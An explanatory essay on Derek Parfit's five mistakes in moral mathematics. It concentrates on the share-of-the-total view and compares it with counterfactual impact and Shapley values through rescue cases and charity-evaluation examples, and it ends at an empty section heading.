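# The share-of-the-total view and Parfit's five mistakes in moral mathematics

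## What are Parfit's five mistakes in moral mathematics?

According to the share-of-the-total view, when several people bring about a result together, each produces an equal share of it. If four people save a hundred lives, for example, each has saved twenty-five. In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued that anyone who chooses between acts on this basis will sometimes choose badly. He described four further errors that people make when many act at once or when one act affects many, and called all five mistakes in "moral mathematics".

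Derek Parfit (1942–2017) was a fellow of All Souls College, Oxford. Richard Yetter Chappell's *Parfit's Ethics* (2021) ranks him among the most important moral philosophers of his time and treats *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and *On What Matters* (2011) as his most significant works. The four parts of *Reasons and Persons* deal with theories that defeat themselves, rationality and time, personal identity, and future generations. In the introduction, Parfit calls himself a revisionist by temperament, because he thought that philosophers should change our beliefs when they are false. In chapter 3, he wanted to change the belief that when very many people act, what any one of them does makes no difference.

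The chapter before Parfit's discussion of the five mistakes explains why they mattered to him. It is about prisoner's dilemmas, in which each person does better for himself by making a certain choice, but everyone does worse if all of them make it. For example, when people can pay into a common fund, each saves money by not paying, but all of them are better off if everyone pays than if nobody does. Parfit thought the solution often has to be moral, and he described four motives that could provide it. People might promise to pay if the others promise too, and keep their word. They might dislike free-riding on others. They might ask, with Kant, whether they could rationally will that everyone act as they do. Or they might care enough about other people to pay for their sake.

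If one payment makes no difference, an altruist has no reason to make it, since it benefits nobody. Some writers accepted this and appealed instead to Kant or to the dislike of free riding. Parfit replied that these motives may fail too. Someone who withholds a useless payment takes nothing from the others, so he is not profiting at their expense. He can also rationally will that everyone withhold payments that would do no good. That leaves conditional promises, which large groups can seldom arrange. It therefore matters a good deal whether the belief is true, and Parfit said that it is false.

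Jonathan Glover, also at Oxford, had written about the problem before Parfit, in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). Parfit wrote in an endnote that his chapter "derives entirely from the stimulus" of one example there, about bandits who rob a village of its lunch. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the authorised Polish translation of that paper, begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that if he refuses, someone else will do it. Glover points out that someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber, so if the excuse is good, it is hard to think of an evil act that it would not cover. Few people take the excuse seriously in such cases, but it is hard to refute for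 those who think that moral decisions should depend mainly on consequences. Glover also discusses two related excuses: that a single act is a drop in the ocean, as people say of gifts to charity, and that one person cannot change the result at all, as they say of voting.

Parfit's five mistakes, each put as the belief that he rejects, are these:

1. Each member of a group produces an equal share of what the group produces.
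2. If an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that particular act matter.
3. A very small chance of doing good or harm counts for nothing, even when the act might affect very many people or when people run the same chance very many times.
4. Very small effects on other people cannot make an act right or wrong, however many people feel them.
5. Effects that other people could never notice cannot make an act right or wrong, however many people the act reaches.

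Parfit thinks mistakes 3, 4 and 5 lead people to believe that no single contribution makes a difference. He discusses equal shares and sets of acts first because his answer to that belief depends on them. Mistakes 4 and 5 differ only in the size of the effect, and he thinks he can answer both with much the same arguments. Imperceptible effects also raise the question of whether a harm the victim cannot notice is a harm at all.

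Parfit doubted whether it was fair to count five mistakes. Suppose someone adds an imperceptible amount to the pain of many people, and nobody else's acts combine with his to make a difference that any of them could feel. Parfit was inclined to think that this person acts wrongly, but he knew many people who disagreed. If they are right, an imperceptible effect matters only when it belongs to a set of acts, meaning several people's acts judged by their combined effect. Ignoring imperceptible effects would then be a special case of ignoring the effects of sets of acts, and the list would have four mistakes.

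Parfit also offers an explanation of why such beliefs come easily. Until the twentieth century, he says, most people lived in small communities, where anyone who did great harm in total had to do serious harm to someone in particular, who would resent it. It was reasonable there to assume that if nobody had a complaint, nobody had done harm. Now one person can have a tiny effect on each of thousands or millions of people, and acts that together do great harm would count as harmless under that assumption.

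### The concepts behind the list

An invented case can introduce the few technical ideas that Parfit's arguments use. Thirty households in a village have no water. Ana and two neighbours could dig a well that would supply all thirty, but two people alone would never reach water. Ana is also the only person who knows how to repair an old pump across the valley, which would supply twelve households there. She has time for only one job. Her neighbours are certain to turn up for the digging.

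On the share-of-the-total view, Ana's share of the well is ten households, two fewer than she could supply with the pump. On the rival counterfactual view, what matters for her choice is how the whole outcome would differ depending on whether she acts. Thirty households get water if she digs, but only twelve do if she goes to the pump, because the well then fails.

Act consequentialism is the theory that the right act is the available one that produces the best outcome. So Ana ought to dig. The theory treats what other people do as part of the circumstances, so if one neighbour is going to stay in bed, Ana ought to repair the pump instead, because two diggers would achieve nothing. Consequentialists disagree about what makes one outcome better than another. Utilitarians look to the sum of benefits minus burdens, while others also care, for example, about how equally people share them. In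 1984 Parfit was not yet convinced that consequentialism is the best moral theory, and his list does not presuppose it. He thought that on any plausible theory people should sometimes try to do what would benefit others most, and anyone who accepts this has to calculate the benefits correctly.

The marginal effect of a contributor is what one more person adds, and the average effect is the group's total divided by its members. With three diggers, the average is ten households, but the marginal effect of the third is thirty, because two diggers supply nobody. If a fourth person joins, the average drops to seven and a half and the newcomer's marginal effect is zero. The well has what Glover calls an absolute threshold, a sharp line between two results, as in an election that a candidate either wins or loses. If each villager instead carried water to one household, every extra carrier would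 supply one more, and the marginal and average effects would be the same. Parfit (1988) places many cases between these extremes, with each further act doing some good, but less and less as the numbers grow. He does so in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft that he never published and in which he gave up the second of his five charges.

The fourth digger also introduces overdetermination, in which a result would still have occurred if any one contributor had acted differently. Each of the four can truthfully say that the well did not depend on him. If only the effects of single acts count, it seems to follow that none of them did anything for the village, although together they gave it water. In a coordination problem, the best choice for one person depends on what the others do. Suppose that there is a good place to dig by the church and a poorer one by the mill, and that the three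 diggers cannot talk beforehand. If the other two are at the mill, Ana does best to go there too. Three people at the mill might each have done the best thing possible given where the others were, and still have dug the worse well. In 1984 Parfit gave these two kinds of case as his reason for saying that it is a mistake to look only at single acts.

So far Ana has known what would happen. Now suppose the chance of finding water is one in two. The expected benefit of an act is the size of the possible benefit multiplied by the chance that the act produces it, so the expected benefit of digging is thirty times one half, or fifteen households. That is still more than the certain twelve from the pump. If the chance were only one in three, the expected benefit would be ten and the pump would be the better choice. We calculate expected harms the same way and subtract them. If digging also carries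 a one in ten chance of cutting a pipe that serves twenty other households, the expected loss is two. With a one in two chance of water, digging then has a net expected benefit of thirteen, still more than twelve. Parfit calls this net figure the expected goodness of the act.

Suppose that Ana digs on those odds and finds dry rock. An act is objectively right if it is what the person ought to do if she knew all the relevant facts, and subjectively right if it is what she ought to do given what she has reason to believe. Digging was therefore subjectively right but objectively wrong. An act can also be objectively right but subjectively wrong. In *Reasons and Persons*, a doctor gives a treatment that is very likely to kill the patient but in fact saves his life. The act is objectively right, but the doctor still deserves blame because blame depends on subjective wrongness. In the 1988 draft,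 Parfit notes that utilitarians have been ridiculed for saying that Hitler's parents acted wrongly in having a child. He replies that the claim means only that it would have been wrong if they had known what would come of it.

Parfit uses a short case to argue that the subjectively right act can differ from the act most likely to be objectively right. Floodwater is rising on ten miners who are all in one of two shafts, and the rescuers must close a floodgate before they can find out which. On the evidence, the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft.

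| | Men in shaft A | Men in shaft B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close gate 1 | 10 saved | 0 saved | 5 |
| Close gate 2 | 0 saved | 10 saved | 5 |
| Close gate 3 | 9 saved | 9 saved | 9 |

Gates 1 and 2 each have an even chance of being the best choice. Gate 3 cannot be the best, because wherever the men are, closing one of the other gates would save one more. Yet the rescuers ought to close gate 3, and nobody who understood their position would blame them for the tenth man's death. Closing either of the other gates would risk all ten lives for the sake of one. Act consequentialism gives the same answer in its subjective form, on which the right act is the one with the greatest expected goodness. In its objective form, the right act is the one that in fact produces the best outcome. Parfit concluded that objective rightness is the ideal of a moral theory but has little practical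 use. People deciding what to do have only their evidence to go on.

People who work on AI safety, trying to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, face these questions when they decide how to spend their time. Many of them are trying to prevent a catastrophe, and if none happens, it may be impossible to say whose work prevented it. Someone choosing between a safety team and another useful job has to decide whether to count an equal share of what the team might achieve or the difference that joining it would make, and how to weigh a chance of success that may be very small. An engineer with doubts about an AI project can also say what Glover's scientist said about the weapons job. Chappell observes that people excuse doing nothing about large shared problems, from climate change to failing democratic institutions, by saying that one individual can't make a difference. He thinks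 Parfit's arguments undermine this excuse, since a tiny effect or a tiny chance can matter a great deal when enough people are involved. How far this applies to a particular job in AI depends on how small the chance is, how many lives are at stake, and who would do the work otherwise.

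## Why is it wrong to credit each helper with an equal share of the result?

Parfit argues against equal shares using two imaginary rescues. In the First Rescue Mission, a hundred miners are stuck in a shaft where floodwater is rising. If four people stand on a platform, their weight will be just enough to raise a lift on long levers and bring all the miners up. Parfit imagines that he can either be one of the four or go elsewhere and save ten other people single-handedly. If he goes elsewhere, a fifth potential rescuer will take his place on the platform. Parfit knows all this when he chooses.

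Parfit first supposes that all five people go to the platform. On the share-of-the-total view, each of them then saves twenty lives or, less literally, does as much good as someone who saves twenty lives. Since twenty is more than ten, the view implies that Parfit ought to go to the platform. But the other four would raise the lift without him, so if he joins them, the ten people he could have saved elsewhere die for nothing, when all 110 could have lived.

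The 1984 printing gives the case this way, and Carter, in *Dilemmas*, sets it as a puzzle for readers of the magazine Philosophy Now in almost the same words. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, and Eggleston (2003), in *Does Participation Matter?*, instead put the share at twenty-five, which is right if the fifth person stays away when Parfit comes, leaving four on the platform. The case allows either reading, and the argument is the same on both, because twenty and twenty-five are each more than ten and the miners come up without Parfit.

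In the Second Rescue Mission, a hundred lives are again in danger, but there is no fifth rescuer. Unless Parfit and three other people all join the rescue, all hundred will die. Parfit could instead go elsewhere and save fifty people by himself. His share of the joint rescue would be twenty-five lives, so on the share-of-the-total view he ought to leave and save the fifty, even though the hundred would die as a result.

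Chappell sets the two cases out as whole outcomes, and the mistake is then easy to see.

| | Parfit's share if he joins | Lives he could save alone | Total saved if he joins | Total saved if he goes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Rescue Mission | 20 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Second Rescue Mission | 25 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

In both cases, comparing the first two columns leads to the wrong choice, and comparing the last two leads to the right one. Chappell concludes that we learn nothing about what to do by dividing a total by the size of the group, as if the number of helpers mattered in itself.

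The share is too big in the First Mission and too small in the Second, so no general discount or bonus would correct both cases. We would have to cut every share by more than half to get the First right and more than double it to get the Second right. Anyone who wants to keep shares has to adjust them to each case, and Parfit tried to do this on behalf of the view's defenders.

### Two repairs

Parfit first repairs the view by subtracting from a person's share whatever their joining takes away from the shares of others. When five people stand on the platform, each has a share of twenty lives. Without Parfit, the other four would have had twenty-five each. His joining therefore reduces their shares by twenty in total, which leaves him with a net share of zero. He could save ten lives elsewhere, so he should go there, which is the right answer. The repair also works if he displaces the fifth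 rescuer. His net share is again zero, because he gains a share of twenty-five and the other person loses the same amount.

The first repair does not change the result in the Second Mission. Nobody's share goes down when Parfit joins, so his own remains twenty-five, and the view still implies that he should leave and save the fifty. Parfit therefore makes a second repair, adding any increase that a person's joining causes in the shares of others. Without him, the other three would save nobody. With him, each of them has a share of twenty-five, so his joining adds seventy-five to their shares. Together with his own twenty-five, that makes a hundred, which is more than fifty, so he should join.

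The same calculation applies to each of the other three, so each of the four counts as saving a hundred lives. Parfit did not regard this as an objection. He said that each does save a hundred, though with the help of the others. But he admitted that a view on which everyone produces the whole benefit is "a quite different view" from the share-of-the-total view.

Parfit worked this out only for his two cases, but we can prove it for any group. Suppose that a group of n people saves V lives with a certain member, and would save W lives without her. On the share-of-the-total view her share is V/n. The other members together have the rest, which is V − V/n. Without her, they would have had W to divide between them. So by joining she changes their shares by

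(V − V/n) − W.

When we add her own share, V/n, we get

V/n + (V − V/n) − W = V − W.

On the counterfactual view, a helper's contribution is the total with her minus the total without her, so the size of the group does not enter the calculation. In the First Mission this is 100 − 100, or zero. In the Second it is 100 − 0, or 100.

The proof does not depend on the shares being equal. Suppose we give her a larger share, s, because she works harder. The others then have V − s, and when we add s back it cancels in the same way. The proof requires only that the shares add up to the whole total, both with her and without her, and that "the others" include anyone who would step in for her, like the fifth rescuer. So any rule for dividing a total becomes the counterfactual view once we correct each person's share for what she gives to others and takes from them. A defender of shares can refuse the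 corrections, but then has to accept the wrong answers in the two missions.

### (C6) and what it does to the word "benefit"

Parfit states the repaired view more simply as (C6): "An act benefits someone if its consequence is that someone is benefited more." He says the same of harm, and adds that the act that benefits people most is the one whose consequence is that people are benefited most. Although "benefit" appears on both sides, the definition is not circular, because Parfit explains how to compare two acts. We add up all the benefits that people would later receive if the agent did the first, subtract their losses, and do the same for the second. The act with the greater net sum benefits people more. It does not matter that other people's acts also help cause these benefits and losses.

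Eggleston points out that Donald Regan had already drawn much the same contrast in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), where he rejected an approach based on "contributory consequences" in favour of the traditional one based on marginal consequences. Parfit thought non-consequentialists should accept (C6) too, if they give any weight to what W. D. Ross called the Principle of Beneficence.

Parfit admits that (C6) changes what we ordinarily mean by "benefit" and "harm". One of the two changes he describes is that an act can benefit someone even if it is only a remote part of the cause. We usually say that someone benefited a person only if his act was the chief or immediate cause of the benefit. On (C6), if a clerk forwards a letter that brings a doctor to a village in time, the clerk has benefited the doctor's patients, provided that the doctor would not otherwise have come.

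The other change, which matters more, is that saving someone does not always count as benefiting him. Suppose that Parfit could easily save either J's life or K's arm, but not both. If he does not save J, someone else certainly will, but nobody else can save K's arm. In ordinary speech, saving J would benefit him more than saving K's arm would benefit K. On (C6), saving J would not benefit him at all, because he would have lived anyway. Parfit ought to save K's arm, and (C6) implies this because saving the arm leaves people better off than saving J would.

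Some philosophers have gone further than Parfit. Eggleston quotes R. M. Hare, who held that to act is to make a difference to the course of events. By that standard, someone who saves J when another rescuer is ready to do so has not acted. This is hard to believe, since he waded into the water and brought J out. Parfit's argument does not depend on Hare's claim.

It seems odd to deny that a man who saves J's life has benefited him, but I doubt that this counts much against Parfit. Someone who wants to keep the ordinary sense of "benefit" can say that the rescuer benefits J more than he would benefit K, but should still save K's arm. He then has to give up the principle that, when we are trying to help, we should do what benefits people most. Parfit keeps the principle by changing what "benefit" means. On either way of talking, K keeps his arm and J keeps his life. In the 1988 draft, Parfit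 still defends the change and limits it to "moral purposes". He says that, in the sense that matters morally, an act harms you only if it is worse for you.

### Does joining count for anything?

Someone could accept all this arithmetic and still feel that there is something good about taking part in a rescue. Eggleston thinks Parfit's objection to equal shares rules this out. On Eggleston's reading, the share-of-the-total view goes wrong in the First Mission because it gives Parfit a moral reason to join the others when his joining achieves nothing. Eggleston therefore finds Parfit inconsistent, since Parfit also says that an act that makes no difference by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

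Petersson replies that the case does not support so strong a conclusion. Someone may believe that joining the rescue has some moral worth without believing that it is worth as much as saving twenty-five lives, or that it outweighs saving the ten people elsewhere. They could still think that Parfit should save the ten.

Petersson is right that the First Mission shows only that taking part is worth less than ten lives, not that it is worthless. But suppose that Parfit could save just one person elsewhere, or only K's arm, while the fifth rescuer is still ready and the miners are still safe. Most people would think that he should go and save the arm. If so, taking a place on the platform that someone else would fill is worth less than an arm, and a defender of participation can claim little more than, perhaps, a reason to join when there is nothing useful to do elsewhere.

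### When the share is the right number

In a note outlining a missing part of the 1988 draft, Parfit says that crediting each helper with an equal share is acceptable only when the average effect equals the marginal effect. When they differ, we should use the marginal effect. This follows from the proof above, since a person's share, V/n, equals the difference she makes, V − W, only if the group would lose exactly one share by losing her.

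Suppose that three teams of four people each save a hundred lives, but build up to that total differently.

| | Saved by one person | By two | By three | By four | Fourth person's share | Fourth person's marginal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds the same | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Each adds less than the one before | 40 | 70 | 90 | 100 | 25 | 10 |
| Each adds more than the one before | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 | 25 | 40 |

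Each member's share is twenty-five in all three teams, but that number is right only in the first. Suppose the fourth member of the second team could save fifteen people alone. On the share-of-the-total view she should stay, since twenty-five is more than fifteen. But if she leaves, the other three save ninety and she saves fifteen, for a total of a hundred and five instead of a hundred. In the third team the error goes the other way. If the fourth member could save thirty people alone, she should leave on this view, but the other three would then save only sixty, and the total would fall from a hundred to ninety.

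Using the wrong number doesn't always lead to the wrong choice. If the fourth member of the second team could save forty people alone, she should do so whether she counts by her share or by her marginal effect. Counting by her share leads her to the wrong choice only when the good she could do elsewhere lies between the two. Parfit chose his numbers so that it does. In the First Mission, the ten lives elsewhere lie between a marginal effect of zero and a share of twenty, and in the Second, the fifty lie between a share of twenty-five and a marginal effect of a hundred. People may reason with shares for a long time without noticing anything wrong partly because almost any way of counting leads to the right choice when the alternative is much better or much worse than joining.

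It also means that shares are at most a shortcut. To know that her share is the right number, the fourth member has to know what the team would do without her. But then she already knows her marginal effect and does not need the share.

### Who counts as a helper?

Anyone who divides a result between helpers has to decide who counts as a helper. A blogger, in *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), compares two ways of sending medicine to someone who will die without it. You can pay either a person or a robot a hundred dollars to deliver it. The share-of-the-total view divides credit between people, so it implies that you save half a life if you use the person and a whole life if you use the robot. Using the robot is then twice as good, although the price is the same and the patient recovers either way. The blogger adds that there would be cases in between, such as an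 octopus or a baby, and that any line between helpers who take a share and those who don't would be arbitrary.

Parfit made a similar point in 1988. He imagined someone with a pint of water to add to a cart that carries water to wounded men in the desert. The water already in the cart may be rain from a gutter, or other people may have poured it in. Parfit asked how the source of that water could affect whether the newcomer should add his pint, when the men are just as thirsty and the pint does them just as much good either way.

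A defender of shares might give the robot's makers a share too. That would remove the difference between the couriers, but it makes the problem worse, because the human courier's teachers and the people who built the road would then get shares as well. As the list of contributors grows, the share of the person who pays the hundred dollars shrinks towards nothing, although the patient's survival still depends on her payment.

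The same blogger gives another case in which crediting each helper equally leads to a worse choice. You can get someone to tell his friend to pull three children out of ponds, which the friend will do, or you can buy a rope from a vending machine and pull out two children yourself. On the share-of-the-total view, you save one life in the first case, because three people share the credit for three lives, and two in the second. You should therefore buy the rope, even though one more child would drown.

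*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* responds to the philosopher Leif Wenar, who had questioned whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a Malawian boy from malaria with a bed net. Wenar asked about the people who first developed the nets, and about the boy's mother, who chose to trust the aid workers. A reader objected in a comment that Wenar was discussing how to assign credit, which is different from deciding what to do. The passage quoted in the post does ask what the donor deserves. Parfit's two missions show that it is a mistake for the donor to divide the boy's life by the number of people involved before deciding whether to give, but they do not show that it is a mistake to divide praise. Parfit also had doubts about dividing blame. He wrote in 1988 that we should not assume there is a fixed quantity of blame to share out, and that if two men murder someone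 together, neither deserves only half of what a single murderer would.

### The best defence of shares

The same blogger knows of no paper that has defended the share-of-the-total view since Parfit attacked it. The closest thing to a defence comes from people who think equal shares are a crude version of something better. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that people who want to do good should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact.

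The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of what groups can achieve and how they can divide it. To calculate it, we imagine the members of a group arriving one at a time, note how much each adds on arrival, and average that amount over every possible order of arrival. The values always add up to the group's total. Members who play the same role get the same value, and someone who would add nothing in any order gets nothing. Members who are not interchangeable get different values, so the rule is more flexible than dividing the total by the number of people.

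Parfit's rescuers are interchangeable, however. In the First Mission, whoever arrives fourth at the platform adds a hundred lives and the others add nothing. If all five go, each is equally likely to be fourth, so each has a Shapley value of twenty lives. In the Second Mission, each has a Shapley value of twenty-five for the same reason. These values are the same as the equal shares, so anyone who compares them with the ten or fifty lives they could save elsewhere makes the same two mistakes.

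Sempere argues that counterfactual reasoning leads to mistakes of its own when several people are choosing. Suppose Alice and Bob have a thousand dollars each. Project P costs two thousand dollars and produces 15 units of good. Projects Q and R cost a thousand each and produce 10 units each. If Alice and Bob both give to P, the world gains 15 units, and each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because the world would have gained nothing without their gift. If Alice funds Q and Bob funds R, the world gains 20 units, and each has a counterfactual impact of 10. Sempere infers that two people who maximise their own counterfactual impact will both choose P. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each if they fund P and 10 each if they fund Q and R, so people who maximise their Shapley values will do better.

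This inference is flawed because the two situations differ in what Bob does as well as in what Alice does, and Alice cannot choose for Bob. Suppose that P achieves nothing unless it gets the full two thousand. If Bob is giving to R, Alice adds nothing by giving to P and 10 by giving to Q, so on the counterfactual view she should give to Q. If Bob is giving to P, she adds 15 by joining him and 10 by giving to Q, so she should join him. If she does not know what he will do, she can compare expected benefits, and on these figures she should choose P only if she thinks he is more than two-thirds likely to choose it.

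Suppose that Bob has paid his thousand dollars into P and cannot get it back. Alice's Shapley value is 7.5 if she completes the project and 10 if she funds Q. If she maximises it, she funds Q, Bob's money goes to waste, and the world gains 10 units instead of 15. A defender can reply that Alice should treat Bob's payment as part of the circumstances, because he is no longer deciding anything. But Alice is then the only agent in the calculation, and with one agent, as Sempere says, the Shapley value is the same as the counterfactual impact. The defender therefore gets the right answer by giving up the Shapley value for counterfactual impact in the case where the two rules disagreed.

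Sempere also describes twenty people who can either work together on a project worth 100 units, in which each person is indispensable, or work alone and produce 10 units each, for a total of 200. Each member's Shapley value in the joint project is 5, so people who maximise Shapley value will work alone. Sempere thinks that people who maximise counterfactual impact will all join the project, because each would count their impact as 100 units rather than 10.

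The answer again depends on what the others would do, and the reasoning is the same as in the blogger's smaller example of this kind. If the other nineteen would go and work alone once one person stayed away, she should stay away, because the total would then be 200 and not 100. If someone else is going to drop out anyway, the project will fail, and she should do her 10 units of good elsewhere. She should join only if the nineteen will take part whatever she does. The total is then 100 if she joins and 10 if she doesn't, so following her Shapley value would lose 90 units. If she is unsure, and her choice will not affect theirs, she should join when the chance that all nineteen will take part is more than one in ten.

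This does not remove the difficulty altogether. If the twenty cannot talk and each is confident that the rest will join, they may all join and produce 100 when they could have produced 200, even though each did the best thing available. This is a coordination problem, like the one the diggers faced at the mill. When people can talk, they don't need Shapley values to solve it, because they can just compare 200 with 100.

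Sempere also offers an informal proof that if everyone maximises Shapley value for the money they spend, they will together do the most good possible. The proof treats every dollar as a separate agent. Money goes to projects in order of Shapley value per dollar, highest first, until it runs out. The argument works if each further dollar given to a project does as much good as the average dollar given to it. When it does less, people will keep putting money into a project after that money could do more good elsewhere.

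People do not always do best when everyone maximises Shapley value, even if we set aside the case where others have already made up their minds. The second team in the table above is a counterexample. It saves forty, seventy, ninety and then a hundred lives as it grows from one person to four. Suppose that each of the four could instead save fifteen people alone. Each has a Shapley value of twenty-five in the full team, so if all of them maximise it, they all stay and save a hundred. On the counterfactual view, one of them should leave, because she adds only ten to the team, and the other three should stay, because the third adds twenty. The four then save a hundred and five in total, and no other arrangement saves more.

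The Shapley value also has the problem of the two couriers, because it depends on how we divide the world into agents. Sempere gives an example with invented figures. An Indian state of ten million people vaccinates 30 per cent of them, and an NGO spends $100,000 on reminders that raise this to 35 per cent, or half a million more people. If the government counts as one agent, the NGO's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, it is about 45,000. Sempere is reassured that the NGO is more cost-effective than the government either way. But the NGO has to choose between its own projects. Suppose it could spend the same money on a clinic that would vaccinate 100,000 people without anyone else's help. Going by Shapley values, it should send the reminders if the government counts as one agent and open the clinic if it counts as ten.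 Counting the government as ten agents would therefore lead to 400,000 fewer vaccinations.

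## If each helper counts the whole result, is the same good counted several times?

On Parfit's repaired view, each of the four people in the Second Rescue Mission saves a hundred lives. These figures add up to four hundred, but only a hundred people were in danger. In the First Rescue Mission, the sum is too low. With all five people on the platform, each saves nobody, so the figures add up to zero, although a hundred miners are saved.

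The three teams from the last section, which also save a hundred lives each, fall between these extremes.

| | Helpers | Difference each one makes | Sum of the differences | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second Rescue Mission | 4 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Team where each adds more than the one before | 4 | 40 | 160 | 100 |
| Team where each adds the same | 4 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Team where each adds less than the one before | 4 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
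| First Rescue Mission, all five on the platform | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The sum of the differences that each helper makes is too high when the helpers need one another and too low when they can replace one another. It is sure to be right only when what each person adds does not depend on who else helps.

There is no contradiction in this, because each figure comes from a different subtraction. Call the four rescuers A, B, C and D. A's figure is what all four achieve minus what B, C and D would achieve without him. B's figure is what all four achieve minus what A, C and D would achieve. The group's figure is what all four achieve minus what would happen if none of them came. The individual figures need not add up to the group's figure. If a safe holding $1,000 has two locks, and two people each have the key to one of them, losing either key would put the whole $1,000 out of reach, but the safe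 still holds only $1,000.

*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses an example to show why we can't add up the differences that several helpers make. Victoria hears about effective giving from Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, and gives $1 million to charities that she finds through Animal Charity Evaluators. She would not have given the money if either organisation had been missing, so Victoria and the two organisations each made a difference of $1 million. To add these up to $3 million, we would have to compare the real world with one in which Victoria does nothing while both organisations carry on, Giving What We Can does not exist while the other two carry on, and Animal Charity Evaluators does not exist while the other two carry on. That world is impossible, because Victoria would both act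 and not act in it. If none of the three had acted, the charities would have received $1 million less.

Differences do add up if each comparison starts where the last one stopped. If the four rescuers in the Second Mission leave one at a time, a hundred lives are lost when the first leaves and no more when the others follow, so the total is a hundred. In the team where each adds less than the one before, the losses are ten, twenty, thirty and forty, which also make a hundred. But only the first person's figure is the number of lives that would have been lost if he alone had stayed away. Each person's figure also depends on the order in which they leave, and nothing about the rescue determines which order to use.

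The right figure depends on what we want it for. Someone deciding whether to join the Second Mission needs to know what her joining would change. It would save a hundred lives, while she could save fifty elsewhere. Someone reporting what the rescue achieved needs the difference the four made together. Someone handing out medals has to decide who deserves them, which may depend on risk, effort and motive. If one rescuer swam to the platform through the flood and another came only because he was promised a fee, they made the same difference, but most people would praise the swimmer more.

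The benefit you should count when deciding whether to act can differ greatly from the credit you deserve. In a comment under *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, a defender of the counterfactual view imagines a project worth $1 billion that many people have worked on and that will fail unless you do one small thing, which costs you $2. If you count only a billionth of the project's value as your benefit, you get $1 and decide not to spend the $2. But you should spend it, even if the others did so much that you deserve no more than a billionth of the credit.

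### Where adding goes wrong

Evaluators make a mistake when they add up the difference each person made to find out what a group achieved. Suppose that a charity needs $5,000 to save a life and can do nothing with less, and two donors give $2,500 each. Each can truthfully report that one more person would have died without their gift. An evaluator who adds the reports finds two lives saved for $5,000, or $2,500 per life. Suppose another charity saves a life for every $4,000. With $20,000 to spend, the evaluator would choose the first charity because she expects it to save eight lives, but it would save four, and the other would have saved five.

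Neither donor necessarily made a mistake. If the other donor's money was already committed, each saved a life for $2,500, which is better than the other charity could offer. But two donors who have not yet committed any money may do worse together if each counts the whole result. The evaluator's mistake was to treat two answers about individual gifts as one answer about the charity.

Adding such reports together can even make a loss look like a gain. If Giving What We Can and Animal Charity Evaluators had each spent $600,000 to win Victoria's donation, each could report moving $1 million for $600,000. The combined total would be $2 million moved for $1.2 million, but together they would have moved only $1 million.

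Reports overlap in the same way when one funder brings in another. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* gives the example of the Against Malaria Foundation spending $1 million on bed nets, which leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would have spent on something else. Without the Against Malaria Foundation, spending on nets would have been $1.4 million lower, and without the Gates Foundation it would have been $400,000 lower. Those figures add up to $1.8 million, although the foundations spent $1.4 million in total. Each foundation also has to subtract whatever good the $400,000 would have done elsewhere.

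According to the post, the comparison must allow for how other people would have reacted. If Britain's aid department would have spent $500,000 on nets had the Against Malaria Foundation spent nothing, the foundation's $1 million added only $500,000 to spending on nets. It also freed the department's $500,000 for other uses, so the foundation can count whatever good that money did.

*Malaria bednet and medicine overlap* warns that estimates can be too low as well as too high when two charities protect the same population. In an invented example, eight in every thousand children in a district die of malaria. A net halves a child's risk, and so does a course of preventive medicine. One charity gives nets to 500 children and another gives medicine to 500. If these are different children, each charity saves two lives on average, for a total of four.

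Now suppose that both charities reach the same 500 children, and that the medicine halves whatever risk remains under a net. Four of these children would die with no help, two with only one kind of help and one with both, so the charities together save three. If each charity ignores the other, each reports saving two lives, and the sum is four. If each reports only what it adds to the other's work, each reports one, and the sum is two. The true total is the number of deaths with neither programme minus the number with both.

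### Who was right about the bed net?

The dispute about the Malawian boy also depends on which question we ask. Leif Wenar raised it in "The Deaths of Effective Altruism" (WIRED, 2024). He was responding to William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, who had written that a few thousand dollars can save a life. Wenar doubted that the donor deserves "all the credit".

*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* accuses Wenar of endorsing the share-of-the-total view, and gives the example of a debate you win by two judges' votes to one. Your victory depended on you and on both judges who voted for you, so each of the three made the whole difference. An earlier reply, *On Leif Wenar's Absurdly Unconvincing Critique of Effective Altruism*, makes the same argument with nine judges and concludes that two things can both cause a third.

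This is true, but it is hardly an objection to the passage that both replies quote. Wenar asked whether the inventors of the nets and the boy's mother also made a difference, and on the counterfactual view they did if the boy would have died without them. The passage does not divide the boy's life by the number of people involved or advise donors to do so. The earlier reply also objects that Wenar cares more about who takes credit for an act than about what the act achieves. If that is fair, he was not making Parfit's first mistake, which is about how to choose what to do.

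The blogger is still right that a donor should not divide the boy's life when deciding whether to give, because the invention is part of the circumstances. The mother's choice matters to the donor because it affects how many lives a gift will save. If a shipment of nets would save ten children with every family using them, but a fifth of families don't, the donor should expect it to save eight. The donor should not then make a further deduction for the mothers who do use the nets.

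Wenar has the better case about credit. As Parfit admits, we usually say that someone benefits a person only if he is the chief or immediate cause of the benefit, so a donor who tells friends that he saved a boy's life may lead them to think he did more than pay. He would be safer saying that one more child would probably have died without his gift. But Wenar's point does not count against MacAskill's claim about how much it costs to prevent a death, which could be true even if donors deserved no credit. A reader of the 2026 post replied similarly that charity evaluators have never claimed all the credit and say only that gifts save people who would otherwise die.

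### Rules for dividing credit

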